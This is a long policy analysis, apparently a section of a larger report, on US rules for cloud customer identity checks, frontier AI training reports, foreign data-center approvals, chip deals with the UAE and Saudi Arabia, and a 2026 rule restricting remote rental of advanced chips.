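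That last item was closer to incident reporting than anything in Biden's terms for federal land, but it would have produced a record of past breaches, not prompt warnings of new ones. A provider had to correct a report that was wrong when filed, but had no express duty to update it if someone stole the weights a week later. The provider also had to certify that the whole report was true and complete, even though only the customer might know about a theft from its own office.

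### The exemption and the power to block accounts

A provider could ask the Secretary of Commerce to excuse it from the identity checks if it ran a program to deter abuse of its services. The provider had to look for warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond to them, for example by suspending the account. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider voluntarily helped criminal investigations and whether it worked with other providers to analyze threats without exposing personal data. An exempt provider still had to report AI training runs, and the Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time.

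The exemption made sense for catching hackers, who can buy stolen identities but may find it harder to hide an attack from the company whose servers they are using. It also gave providers a reason to monitor accounts more closely, within legal limits, and most of the customers they monitored would be innocent.

Commerce could also order US providers to refuse certain accounts or attach conditions to them. It could target an entire country if a significant number of people there obtained or resold US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or a foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. The Secretary first had to consult other departments and consider the effects on legitimate business and on US providers' ability to compete.

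An order could last 365 days and be extended. The proposal's introduction said an order would bind providers 30 days after publication, but the draft regulation allowed 180 days. Either delay is too long to stop a hacker who changes servers every few days, so the power was better suited to acting against resellers that serve hackers year after year.

The maximum civil penalty for a violation was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a frontier training run, twice the transaction value could be hundreds of millions of dollars. A willful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

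### Objections to the identity checks

Commerce had asked for views in September 2021, before Biden's order added the AI provisions, and received 21 comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security summarized and answered them in the January proposal without naming the commenters.

Commenters generally supported checking the identity of all prospective customers, and many wanted broad record-keeping requirements. Some doubted that these measures would work, because experienced hackers know how to get past identity checks. This is the most serious objection, and Commerce did not directly rebut it. The checks might still stop careless attackers and give investigators records of payments and IP addresses, but skilled criminals would be more likely than honest customers to avoid the burden.

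Most commenters also expected substantial costs. Commerce, which estimated them at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, replied that providers could fit their programs to their size and risks. A US reseller could adopt its supplier's program instead of writing one. But Commerce refused to exempt small firms as a group, because an attacker could use a small provider to reach a much larger network. That reasoning is sound for hacking, where a single server can do damage, but weaker for frontier training, which requires more machines than a small host has.

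Some comments on privacy asked Commerce to respect European and Californian data-protection law, while others wanted police to have easier access to records that European law had made harder to obtain. Commerce answered that its proposal complied with these laws, either because they did not protect the information or because an exemption applied. It did not analyze each law individually.

Many commenters hoped that following good security practices would spare them the cost of the checks, while others thought any exemption would defeat the purpose of the 2021 order. Commerce kept the exemption but required a formal application. Some commenters warned that the threat of blocked accounts would drive foreign customers to foreign providers, so Commerce required the Secretary to consider competitive harm before issuing an order. Commerce also agreed that a US provider's foreign subsidiaries should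 not count as US providers.

### The September 2024 proposal for developers and cluster owners

The January proposal did not require reports on American developers. Commerce turned to them in a second proposal, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. It applied to US citizens, permanent residents and organizations, and to anyone located in the United States, if they did or planned to do either of the following within six months:

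- train an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations
- acquire, build or come to possess a cluster with connections faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training

A cluster just above the speed threshold could complete a reportable training run in about a month. If it worked at 40 percent of its theoretical maximum, the run would take

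10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds,

or 29 days. A developer with a smaller cluster could reach 10^26 operations by training for longer, and would then have to report the run but not the machines.

The proposal did not specify the precision of the operations, which affects how many chips it takes to reach the cluster threshold. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 chips at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit.

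Commerce thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It planned to raise or otherwise revise the thresholds as the technology advanced. It would have needed to, because by IFP's figures 100,000 H100s need less than 90 megawatts, under a tenth of the power of the data center planned at Savannah River. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and Commerce planned to cover them in a separate survey.

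Reporting followed a fixed schedule:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice of covered activities, including plans for the next six months | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| Answers to Commerce's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| Revised submission, if the first was incomplete | 14 days after Commerce gives notice |
| Answers to requests for clarification | 7 days |
| Statement that there is nothing new to report | Each quarter, for seven quarters after a notice of covered activities |

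The notice had to identify only the activities. Commerce's follow-up questions would cover the physical and digital security of the training process, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests. For example, Commerce wanted to know whether a model could help non-state groups obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Companies also had to describe what they had done to fix the problems they found.

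None of these requirements set a minimum security standard. A company with weak defenses could comply by describing them accurately. The requirements also didn't expressly oblige companies to report a theft. If someone stole a model's weights on April 16, the company's next regular notice would be due on July 15 and would cover training runs and clusters, not breaches. Commerce might not learn of the theft until the company answered its questions in August or later.

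The duty resembled a general law rather than a condition on access, because a company received nothing in return for complying and could avoid the duty only by staying below the thresholds. But it applied to very few firms.

The reports would have been valuable to a spy, since they would have described the defenses of the country's leading AI developers. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, but under the draft, companies would have emailed their quarterly notices. The law generally barred officials from publishing the answers, so the public would not have seen the test results.

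Some critics thought the proposal was too narrow. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The institute asked for broader quarterly reports that would describe red-team results and safety practices more accurately, a confidential channel for workers at the companies, and a registry of chips to track large collections of hardware. The channel and the registry could expose gaps in self-reporting. An employee may know about a failed test that the company left out, and a registry could lead officials to a cluster whose owner never filed.

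### The legal basis and status of the two proposals

The January proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate certain foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. The act is a natural basis for rules on foreign customers, but not for the domestic checks that Heim and colleagues wanted to add.

The Federal Register notice in September instead relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information for studies of whether US industry can support national defense. Commerce reasoned that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software would build frontier models into their products, so officials needed to know whether those models were available, reliable and secure against attack. This argument is convincing for a model that the military may use, but weaker for one intended only for consumers.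 Commerce answered that the defense industry must also prepare for enemies who misuse such models. It had already used the same power in January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as frontier developers, so it could collect some of this information without a final rule.

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. This removed the presidential instruction behind the September proposal and behind the January proposal's terms on AI training and foreign resellers, but left in place Trump's 2021 order on identity checks. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the September proposal as unfinished that November. Commerce appears not to have completed either rule since. A new president could order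 similar reports if Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers.

### Remote-access bills in Congress

Congress has also considered extending export controls to rented chips. The Remote Access Security Act would require foreign entities to have a Commerce Department license before using controlled technology through a cloud network (Bloomberg Government, *BGOV Bill Analysis*, 2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*). Senator David McCormick's bill of the same name went to that committee in December 2025 (WTFVote, *Remote Access Security Act*).

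Providers would still need to check customers' identities under a licensing law, because they cannot tell that a customer needs a license unless they know the customer is foreign. A customer who expects a refusal has good reason to conceal this by buying through an American company or a reseller.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, on June 26, 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, as IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reported. Gottheimer said it would give companies the legal clarity they need to come forward. That would help a provider that suspects misuse but worries about disclosing it, though the bill would not require providers to look for misuse.

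All three of the main frontier AI proposals before Congress in December 2026 would give the Commerce Department a larger role by relying on a regulator inside it. Commerce has also issued an interim final rule on remote access without waiting for the Senate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule on November 15.

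## Approval of foreign data centers to receive US chips

Once an American AI chip reaches a foreign data center, the US government has little direct power over how the owner guards or uses it. The best time to set terms is before shipment, because exporters need a license to send advanced chips to many countries. A foreign firm filling a large data center may need a series of licenses and can't be sure when each will arrive. Since 2024 the Commerce Department has offered some operators faster or larger deliveries if they accept security and reporting duties.

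### The 2024 program for data centers

On October 2, 2024, the US Commerce Department published a rule in the Federal Register that extended its validated end-user program to data centers. Under the program, the government approves foreign facilities in advance to receive controlled goods without a license for each shipment. It had previously covered only China and India, and its members included a Samsung memory-chip factory in Xi'an and a Boeing parts plant in Tianjin. The new rule allowed data centers to apply from any country where advanced chips needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

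An applicant had to give Commerce:

- its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and its links with governments, armed forces and organizations on US blacklists
- the controlled equipment it wanted, why it needed it, and how much compute each use would take
- its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented this
- its physical security, network layout and service providers, and its rules on which employees could enter the building or log in
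- a security plan covering cybersecurity, activity logs, staff vetting, customers' access, and the handling and reporting of incidents
- its plan for keeping Chinese equipment and vendors out of the supply chain
- its export-control training and compliance procedures

The customer list was a demanding requirement for a cloud provider because the names of potential customers are commercially sensitive. It also let officials compare those names with the blacklists before any chips left the United States.

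When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the program, it said that a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments would decide on applications. Under the rule, the committee would consider the applicant's export-control record and its ability to prevent misuse or diversion of its computing power. The host country would also have to give the US government assurances about safe and secure use. A well-run data center could therefore fail to win approval because its government would not negotiate those assurances.

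The rule set no minimum level of security. Applicants would describe their own measures, and Commerce would then write conditions into each approval letter to suit the risk. Commerce's examples included barring anyone who worked for a blacklisted organization and capping the computing power available to countries of concern. According to the rule's introduction, the cybersecurity plan should cover compliance with relevant NIST standards, but the binding text required only a "cybersecurity plan". Outsiders therefore could not tell from the rule how strict any approval would be.

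Commerce expected about ten applications. It relied on an existing estimate of 29.4 minutes of paperwork per submission, which is hard to believe for an application that includes a network plan and a six-part security plan. The rule took effect immediately and without public comment because the export-control statute exempts such rules from the usual procedure.

### Reports, inspections and revocation

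An approved data center had to report to Commerce every January and July. Each report covered the chips the center held, when they arrived and who received them, how the center was using its computing power, and what each current customer was using that power for. The operator had to let US officials inspect its records and visit the site to check that it was meeting the conditions. It could use the chips only at its own approved facilities and needed separate permission to transfer them to another company, even in the same country.

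The rule required applicants to have a plan for reporting incidents, but it set no deadline and did not define an incident. Operators also had to promptly report any "material or substantive change" relating to the approval. A change of ownership would clearly count, but an operator could argue that a theft of model weights did not.

Commerce could revise, suspend or revoke an approval, in whole or in part, and the rule did not limit the grounds. Revocation would stop only future deliveries, so the threat was weakest against an operator that already had all the chips it needed. A rejected applicant could still seek ordinary licenses, so the program had to offer enough speed and certainty to justify the extra disclosure.

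The conditions could also end without any decision about the operator's security. If Commerce later dropped the license requirement for certain chips at that location, the operator no longer had to meet the conditions the government had negotiated for those chips.

### Universal and national approval under the AI Diffusion Rule

Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended the license requirement for advanced chips worldwide and divided the data center program in two. Companies based in the United States or 18 favored places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could apply for universal status, while those from most other countries could apply for national status.

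| Subject | Universal validated end-user | National validated end-user |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One approval for most of the world | A separate approval for each country |
| Limit on chips | A share of the company's worldwide computing power | A fixed amount per company in each country |
| Customer lists | Not required | Required in the application and twice a year |
| Further conditions | None beyond the published guidelines | Possible, depending on the location |
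| Proof of location | Not required in the application | An account of how the operator would verify that chips had not left the country |

Both kinds of operator had to follow the same security guidelines, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in full. These guidelines were much more specific than the 2024 program. A data center had to meet FedRAMP's high-impact standards plus nine further controls from NIST's catalog. An outside assessor with FedRAMP experience had to certify compliance every year. The server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either a 24-hour roving guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

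The strictest terms protected the weights of the most advanced models. An operator had to keep them on devices that no other organization used, and had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that led to them. If a thief could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined channel. For a model whose weights fill one terabyte, the threshold would be

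10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second.

An ordinary internet connection is far faster than that, so the rule would have covered almost any general-purpose link to the weights. RAND places similar measures at its third and fourth security levels.

The guidelines also gave operators 30 days to report theft, loss or tampering. That deadline appeared in the paragraph on shipping, so it clearly covered stolen chips but not necessarily a hacker copying a model. A broader clause required operators to tell the bureau whenever they failed to meet any requirement, but it set no deadline.

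### How the caps favored large American companies

The Diffusion Rule measured its limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing the limits by that figure shows how many H100s they allowed outside the favored countries:

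| Limit | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, for a country that gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end-user, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end-user, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

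Approved data centers did not count toward their country's allocation. A company in a country that had used up its 50,000 chips could keep growing if it accepted the security guidelines. This made approval much more valuable than if it had only sped up the paperwork.

A universal user could place up to 25 percent of its worldwide AI computing power outside the favored countries, with no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. Under the 7 percent limit, a company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s could put 140,000 in Malaysia, for example, while a company with 100,000 could put only 7,000 there. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so they had the most to gain from limits based on how much a company already had.

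The percentage limits did not always favor universal users over foreign rivals. A national user could hold 320,000 chips in one country by 2027, while a universal user would have needed about 4.6 million worldwide to hold that many in one country. The larger advantage for universal users was administrative, since Amazon or Microsoft could get one approval for most of the world, with a decision expected within 30 days of a complete application, and would not have to hand over customer lists. Each company still had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. An Emirati or Indian competitor needed a separate approval for every country and might have to wait for its government to reach an arrangement with the US government.

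### The end of the Diffusion Rule

Most of the rule's duties were due to begin on May 15, 2025, and the main security duties in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*. Companies and allied governments had objected to the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration told its export officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. No operator had to pass the annual assessment, so nobody learned what the security guidelines would cost or whether foreign data centers could meet them.

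The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Some exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied, and in May 2026 the bureau clarified that a 2023 rule remained in force. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even if the data center was in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates.

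On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. It also restricts data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that two parts of the old rule survive: an exception for chip manufacturers, and the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

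### Microsoft's agreement with G42

While the Commerce Department was writing general rules, the US government was making individual arrangements in the Gulf. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose past dealings with Chinese firms had worried American officials. The two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they developed in consultation with the US and Emirati governments.

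The companies announced the agreement without publishing its full text. By their account, it commits them to comply with US and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI, and to strengthen security at their shared facilities. That May, Microsoft told Reuters it could impose financial penalties on G42 for breaking its commitments and enforce them through arbitration in London. This makes a private company responsible for policing its own business partner. Microsoft knows far more about G42's operations than a Commerce Department official would, but it has also invested in G42 and would lose money by exposing a serious breach.

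G42 later said that its Regulated Technology Environment, a controlled computing environment for its American chips, meets US security and export-control requirements. To do that, the system would have to keep the controlled machines apart from G42's other equipment, limit who could use them and record how they were used. G42's description is evidence of what the company promised, but not of how well the system works.

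In November 2025 Microsoft said that licenses from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in its own data centers in the UAE. The Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 that September. Microsoft was to operate this hardware itself, so the figures do not show how much G42 received.

### The 2025 authorizations for G42 and Humain

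On November 19, 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized exports directly to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The statement named no standard, deadline or penalty.

The Commerce Department said it was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance, which leaves open whether it had settled the conditions by then. Hawkins, in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, reported that people familiar with the approvals declined to describe the specific security conditions. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, also had only the official summary. The companies may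 have accepted duties as strict as those in the Diffusion Rule, or much weaker ones.

The public record therefore differs greatly between arrangements:

| Arrangement | Published terms | Terms known only through summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Validated end-user program (2024) | Application contents, report dates, inspections and sample conditions | The conditions in each approval letter |
| Microsoft and G42 (2024) | No full text | Compliance commitments, penalties and arbitration |
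| G42 and Humain (2025) | The maximum number of chips | All security and reporting duties |
| UAE export rule (2026) | Eligible recipients, and a deadline for G42 | The UAE's commitments to prevent diversion |

### License-free chips for the UAE

Eight months after the authorizations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into a group of close partners and made more exceptions to the licensing rules available, in a rule that took effect on July 10 (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility*, 2026).

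Exports of advanced AI chips still required approval of each recipient. According to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, the Emirati government, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 no longer needed licenses for these chips. American companies operating in the Emirates, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, were also exempt. The approval for the Emirati government covers its Ministry of Defense but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.

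The rule set an unusual condition for G42 and Core42. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) quotes it as requiring them to "become U.S. companies" by April 10, 2027, but Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* says the approval expires on April 6 unless the bureau gives notice. April 6 is 270 days after the rule took effect and April 10 is 270 days after its publication on July 14, which probably explains the difference.

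Becoming an American company could make it easier for US courts and agencies to act against G42 if it breaks its promises, but it would not make G42's servers harder to hack. The deadline also preserves some of the leverage that the US would otherwise give up by allowing license-free access, since G42 can lose its status in 2027 even if nobody proves a violation.

The rule's effect on the 2025 conditions is harder to judge. Under the validated end-user program, conditions expired when Commerce removed the license requirement behind them. If G42's authorization worked the same way, the July rule could have released it from duties it accepted eight months earlier. Commerce could prevent this by putting those duties in a separate agreement. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that the bureau justified the new status partly by the UAE's commitments to protect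 sensitive technology from diversion, but a government's general commitment differs from a data center's duty to report a breach.

It is also much easier to establish what the US approved than what arrived. The figure of 35,000 chips was a ceiling, and Commerce did not promise to publish deliveries or the results of its monitoring. In July 2026, G42 was still building what would be the largest computing center outside the United States, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026). That November, turmoil at Nvidia threatened to complicate the projects in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026).

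### The American AI exports program

President Trump created a separate program in July 2025 to promote exports of complete AI systems. Executive Order 14320 directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose packages of hardware, data systems, models and applications for foreign customers. Each package must include measures to secure its AI models and systems. Commerce can choose priority packages, which may then receive federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

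The order has no equivalent of the Diffusion Rule's security guidelines. It requires no yearly outside assessment or inspections of the customer's data center, and it sets no deadline for reporting a theft. Participants must still obey export controls, so the license for a package containing restricted chips could impose stricter duties. A federal lender could also write security terms into a loan and stop payments if the borrower broke them. The program itself mainly adds a reward for exporting, and other agencies can attach conditions to that reward.

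### Leverage and secrecy in the Gulf

Supporters of the Gulf approvals see them as a way to influence security in countries where Congress cannot regulate. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes them as part of a policy of "compute diplomacy" and as a regulatory precedent. If the United States simply refused, it would have no right to inspect a Gulf data center, and the owner could look for Chinese chips instead. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reported that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security. Al Kaissi's company gains directly from the change, but a customer that depends on American chips does have a reason to accept American terms.

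Washington has less leverage over a customer it also depends on. Freifeld reported that Commerce justified the July rule by citing the UAE's help against Iran and more than $1 trillion in Emirati investment in the United States. An administration that values those things may hesitate to cut off G42 over a late report or a badly protected server. It would need milder penalties, such as delaying part of an order, for its threats to be credible.

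Secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside the government to judge the bargain. Officials have good reason to hide details of a site's defenses, but the Diffusion Rule showed that a government can publish its security standards, audit schedule and some reporting deadlines without exposing any particular data center. Commerce could publish the same information for G42 and Humain and say whether inspectors have visited.

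Critics also worry that G42 could rent its computing power to Chinese users, as Mattone reported. Regular reports might not reveal this, because the operator prepares the list of customers and may not know who is behind a shell company. The 2024 program's on-site reviews provided a partial check, and the outside assessors in the Diffusion Rule would have provided another. An inspector can count chips during a visit, but needs records or technical checks to find out who used them before it.

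The choice of favored countries has caused disputes under both administrations. The Diffusion Rule left Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, off its list of 18 and gave their companies no route to universal status. In 2026 the UAE gained license-free access to chips for named recipients, while the November rule imposed a license requirement on Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Commerce says those five countries present a higher risk of diversion. That can justify different treatment, but the claim is hard to test because the UAE's safeguards are mostly unpublished.

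Individual deals also invite suspicion about motives. The July rule promised favorable review of applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks. The investment does not prove that MGX received better treatment in return, but published approval criteria, applied to every applicant, would make it easier to tell whether that treatment was justified.

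## The November 2026 US rule on renting chips remotely

For years, US export controls restricted who could receive an advanced AI chip but not who could use one over a network. A Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent the same chips in Singapore or Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted large rentals of this kind since November 19, 2026, under an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The comment period closes on January 19, 2027.

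The bureau calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, throughout the rule, following an executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is a high-end AI chip of the kind earlier rules already controlled, so the new name does not limit the rule to superhuman systems.

### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

The gap came from the bureau's own reading of the law. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that the export regulations did not cover computing power supplied through a cloud service, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau also took the view that nothing was exported when a foreigner used a program on an American server without downloading it or receiving any code.

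The bureau's guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries still needed a license to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, as Wise explained in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* for the law firm Crowell & Moring. A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a license to buy a cluster, but not to rent one from an unrelated local company.

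### What section 744.24 restricts

The November rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. A company now needs a license to export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows they are going to a data center that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, most importantly China (including Hong Kong). The bureau will decide applications case by case.

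The license requirement depends on the data center as a whole, not only on the chips that the Chinese customer uses, so one large Chinese customer can complicate every later purchase of chips for that site. Suppose an operator in Germany already rents a large cluster to a Chinese developer and orders more chips for the same data center to serve a Japanese carmaker. Under the rule's wording, the new order also needs a license, because the data center serves a covered customer at large scale.

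"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the January 2024 proposal, so an exporter can't protect itself by choosing not to find out. Chip exporters and data centers must carry out "robust due diligence" to learn whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls a customer, even through intermediaries. This inquiry is broader than the licensing test. For example, a Singaporean startup with a Chinese minority investor warrants closer scrutiny, but its rentals don't need a license for that reason alone if its headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore. A developer founded in China could try to escape the licensing test by moving both abroad, and the ownership checks might then be the only way to detect its connection to China.

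The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator that rents machines to a local reseller needs to consider who the reseller's customers are. US providers would have had to do something similar under the January 2024 proposal on foreign resellers.

Morrison Foerster describes two further provisions that make the control hard to avoid:

- A license may become necessary after the chips have arrived. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later begins renting above the threshold to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license. This applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale, such as a company that bought the data center second-hand.
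- Building the chips into a foreign-made product does not remove them from the rule. US export law usually ignores a small share of American content in foreign goods, but companies that know of a prohibited use cannot rely on that allowance here.

The control still depends on an export or a transfer abroad, and the bureau says the control targets overseas data centers. It does not appear to apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that case if it became law.

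### How many chips the threshold allows

Computing power is "significant" when access exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). An H100's TPP is about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Newer chips reach the threshold sooner because TPP uses whichever bit length gives the highest result, and recent Nvidia chips are especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300, which the Commerce Department cleared for G42 and Humain in 2025, performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second.

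| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so a customer that rents three racks is over the limit. Commerce approved up to 35,000 GB300s for each of the two Gulf companies, 175 times the limit.

The threshold is also far below what a frontier developer needs. At 40 percent of their theoretical maximum, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which Commerce proposed in September 2024 to require reporting. At IFP's prices, these chips cost about $34 million to install, or $8.6 million a year over their working life. The rule therefore covers many customers that could not train a leading model but could fine-tune a smaller one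 or run an existing model for large numbers of users. This fits the bureau's aim of restricting computing power for "training or running" advanced models.

A limit on TPP restricts how much hardware a customer can use at once, but not for how long. A company that rents 2,000 H100s for a day exceeds the limit. One that rents 700 for three years does not, even though it gets more than 380 times as much computing. Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme would have counted total operations instead, which is a better guide to what a customer could train. A capacity limit is easier to administer because the operator knows before the contract starts whether a rental needs a license.

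The threshold applies to total rentals at a single data center or across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 400 H100s at each of two sites. Each rental has a TPP of about 6.3 million, but if the sites are linked, the total is 12.6 million and the operator needs a license for further chips. The developer could avoid this by renting from unconnected companies. Doing so would slow a large training run, which needs fast connections between chips, but would matter much less for running a finished model.

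It is also unclear whether an operator must add different customers' computing power together. The bureau's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese startups with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, even though each would be far below it. A cautious operator will count them together until the bureau gives guidance. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also lists the threshold and the method of aggregation among the main subjects for public comment.

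### The exception for recommender systems

The rule does not require a license for computing power used in "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online store displays or which videos appear in a social media feed. The bureau reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception is valuable to Chinese retailers and social media companies, which need large numbers of chips to serve customers outside China.

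The exception is also the hardest part of the rule to police. The rest of section 744.24 depends on who the customer is and how much it rents, which an operator can investigate through contracts and bills, but the exception depends on what the customer does with the machines. The same chips can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model overnight, and a provider usually cannot see the difference without access to the customer's code. An operator could require a written promise from the customer, but could not tell from the promise alone whether it was true.

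### Licenses for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who the data center's customers are. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The requirement does not apply to chips for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter or other party transferring the chips files the required reports. An American cloud provider can therefore expand in Malaysia with less delay than a Malaysian competitor. The exemption covers only this country-based requirement, so the American provider still needs a license if it plans to rent above the threshold to a Chinese AI developer.

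The following examples show how the two requirements combine, leaving aside other controls such as the Entity List.

| Data center receiving the chips | Chinese customers | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| German company, in Germany | None | No |
| German company, in Germany | AI developer renting 500 H100s | No, below the threshold |
| German company, in Germany | AI developer renting 1,000 H100s | Yes |
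| German company, in Germany | Retailer renting 1,000 H100s only for recommendations | No |
| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | None | Yes, because of the country |
| American company, in Malaysia | None | No, if the exporter reports |
| American company, in Malaysia | AI developer renting 1,000 H100s | Yes |

The bureau will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and has threatened them with measures that include import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. Poor customer checks at a Malaysian data center could therefore affect Malaysian exporters with no connection to AI.

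### No stated duty to protect the machines or report a breach

The main duties under the rule are to investigate customers, obtain licenses and, for the American exemption, file reports about exports. Neither the bureau's summary nor the accounts by Morrison Foerster and Wiley mention a cybersecurity standard for data centers or a duty to report a hack. Morrison Foerster advises operators to review their customer checks, supply chains and contracts, but lists no new security measures.

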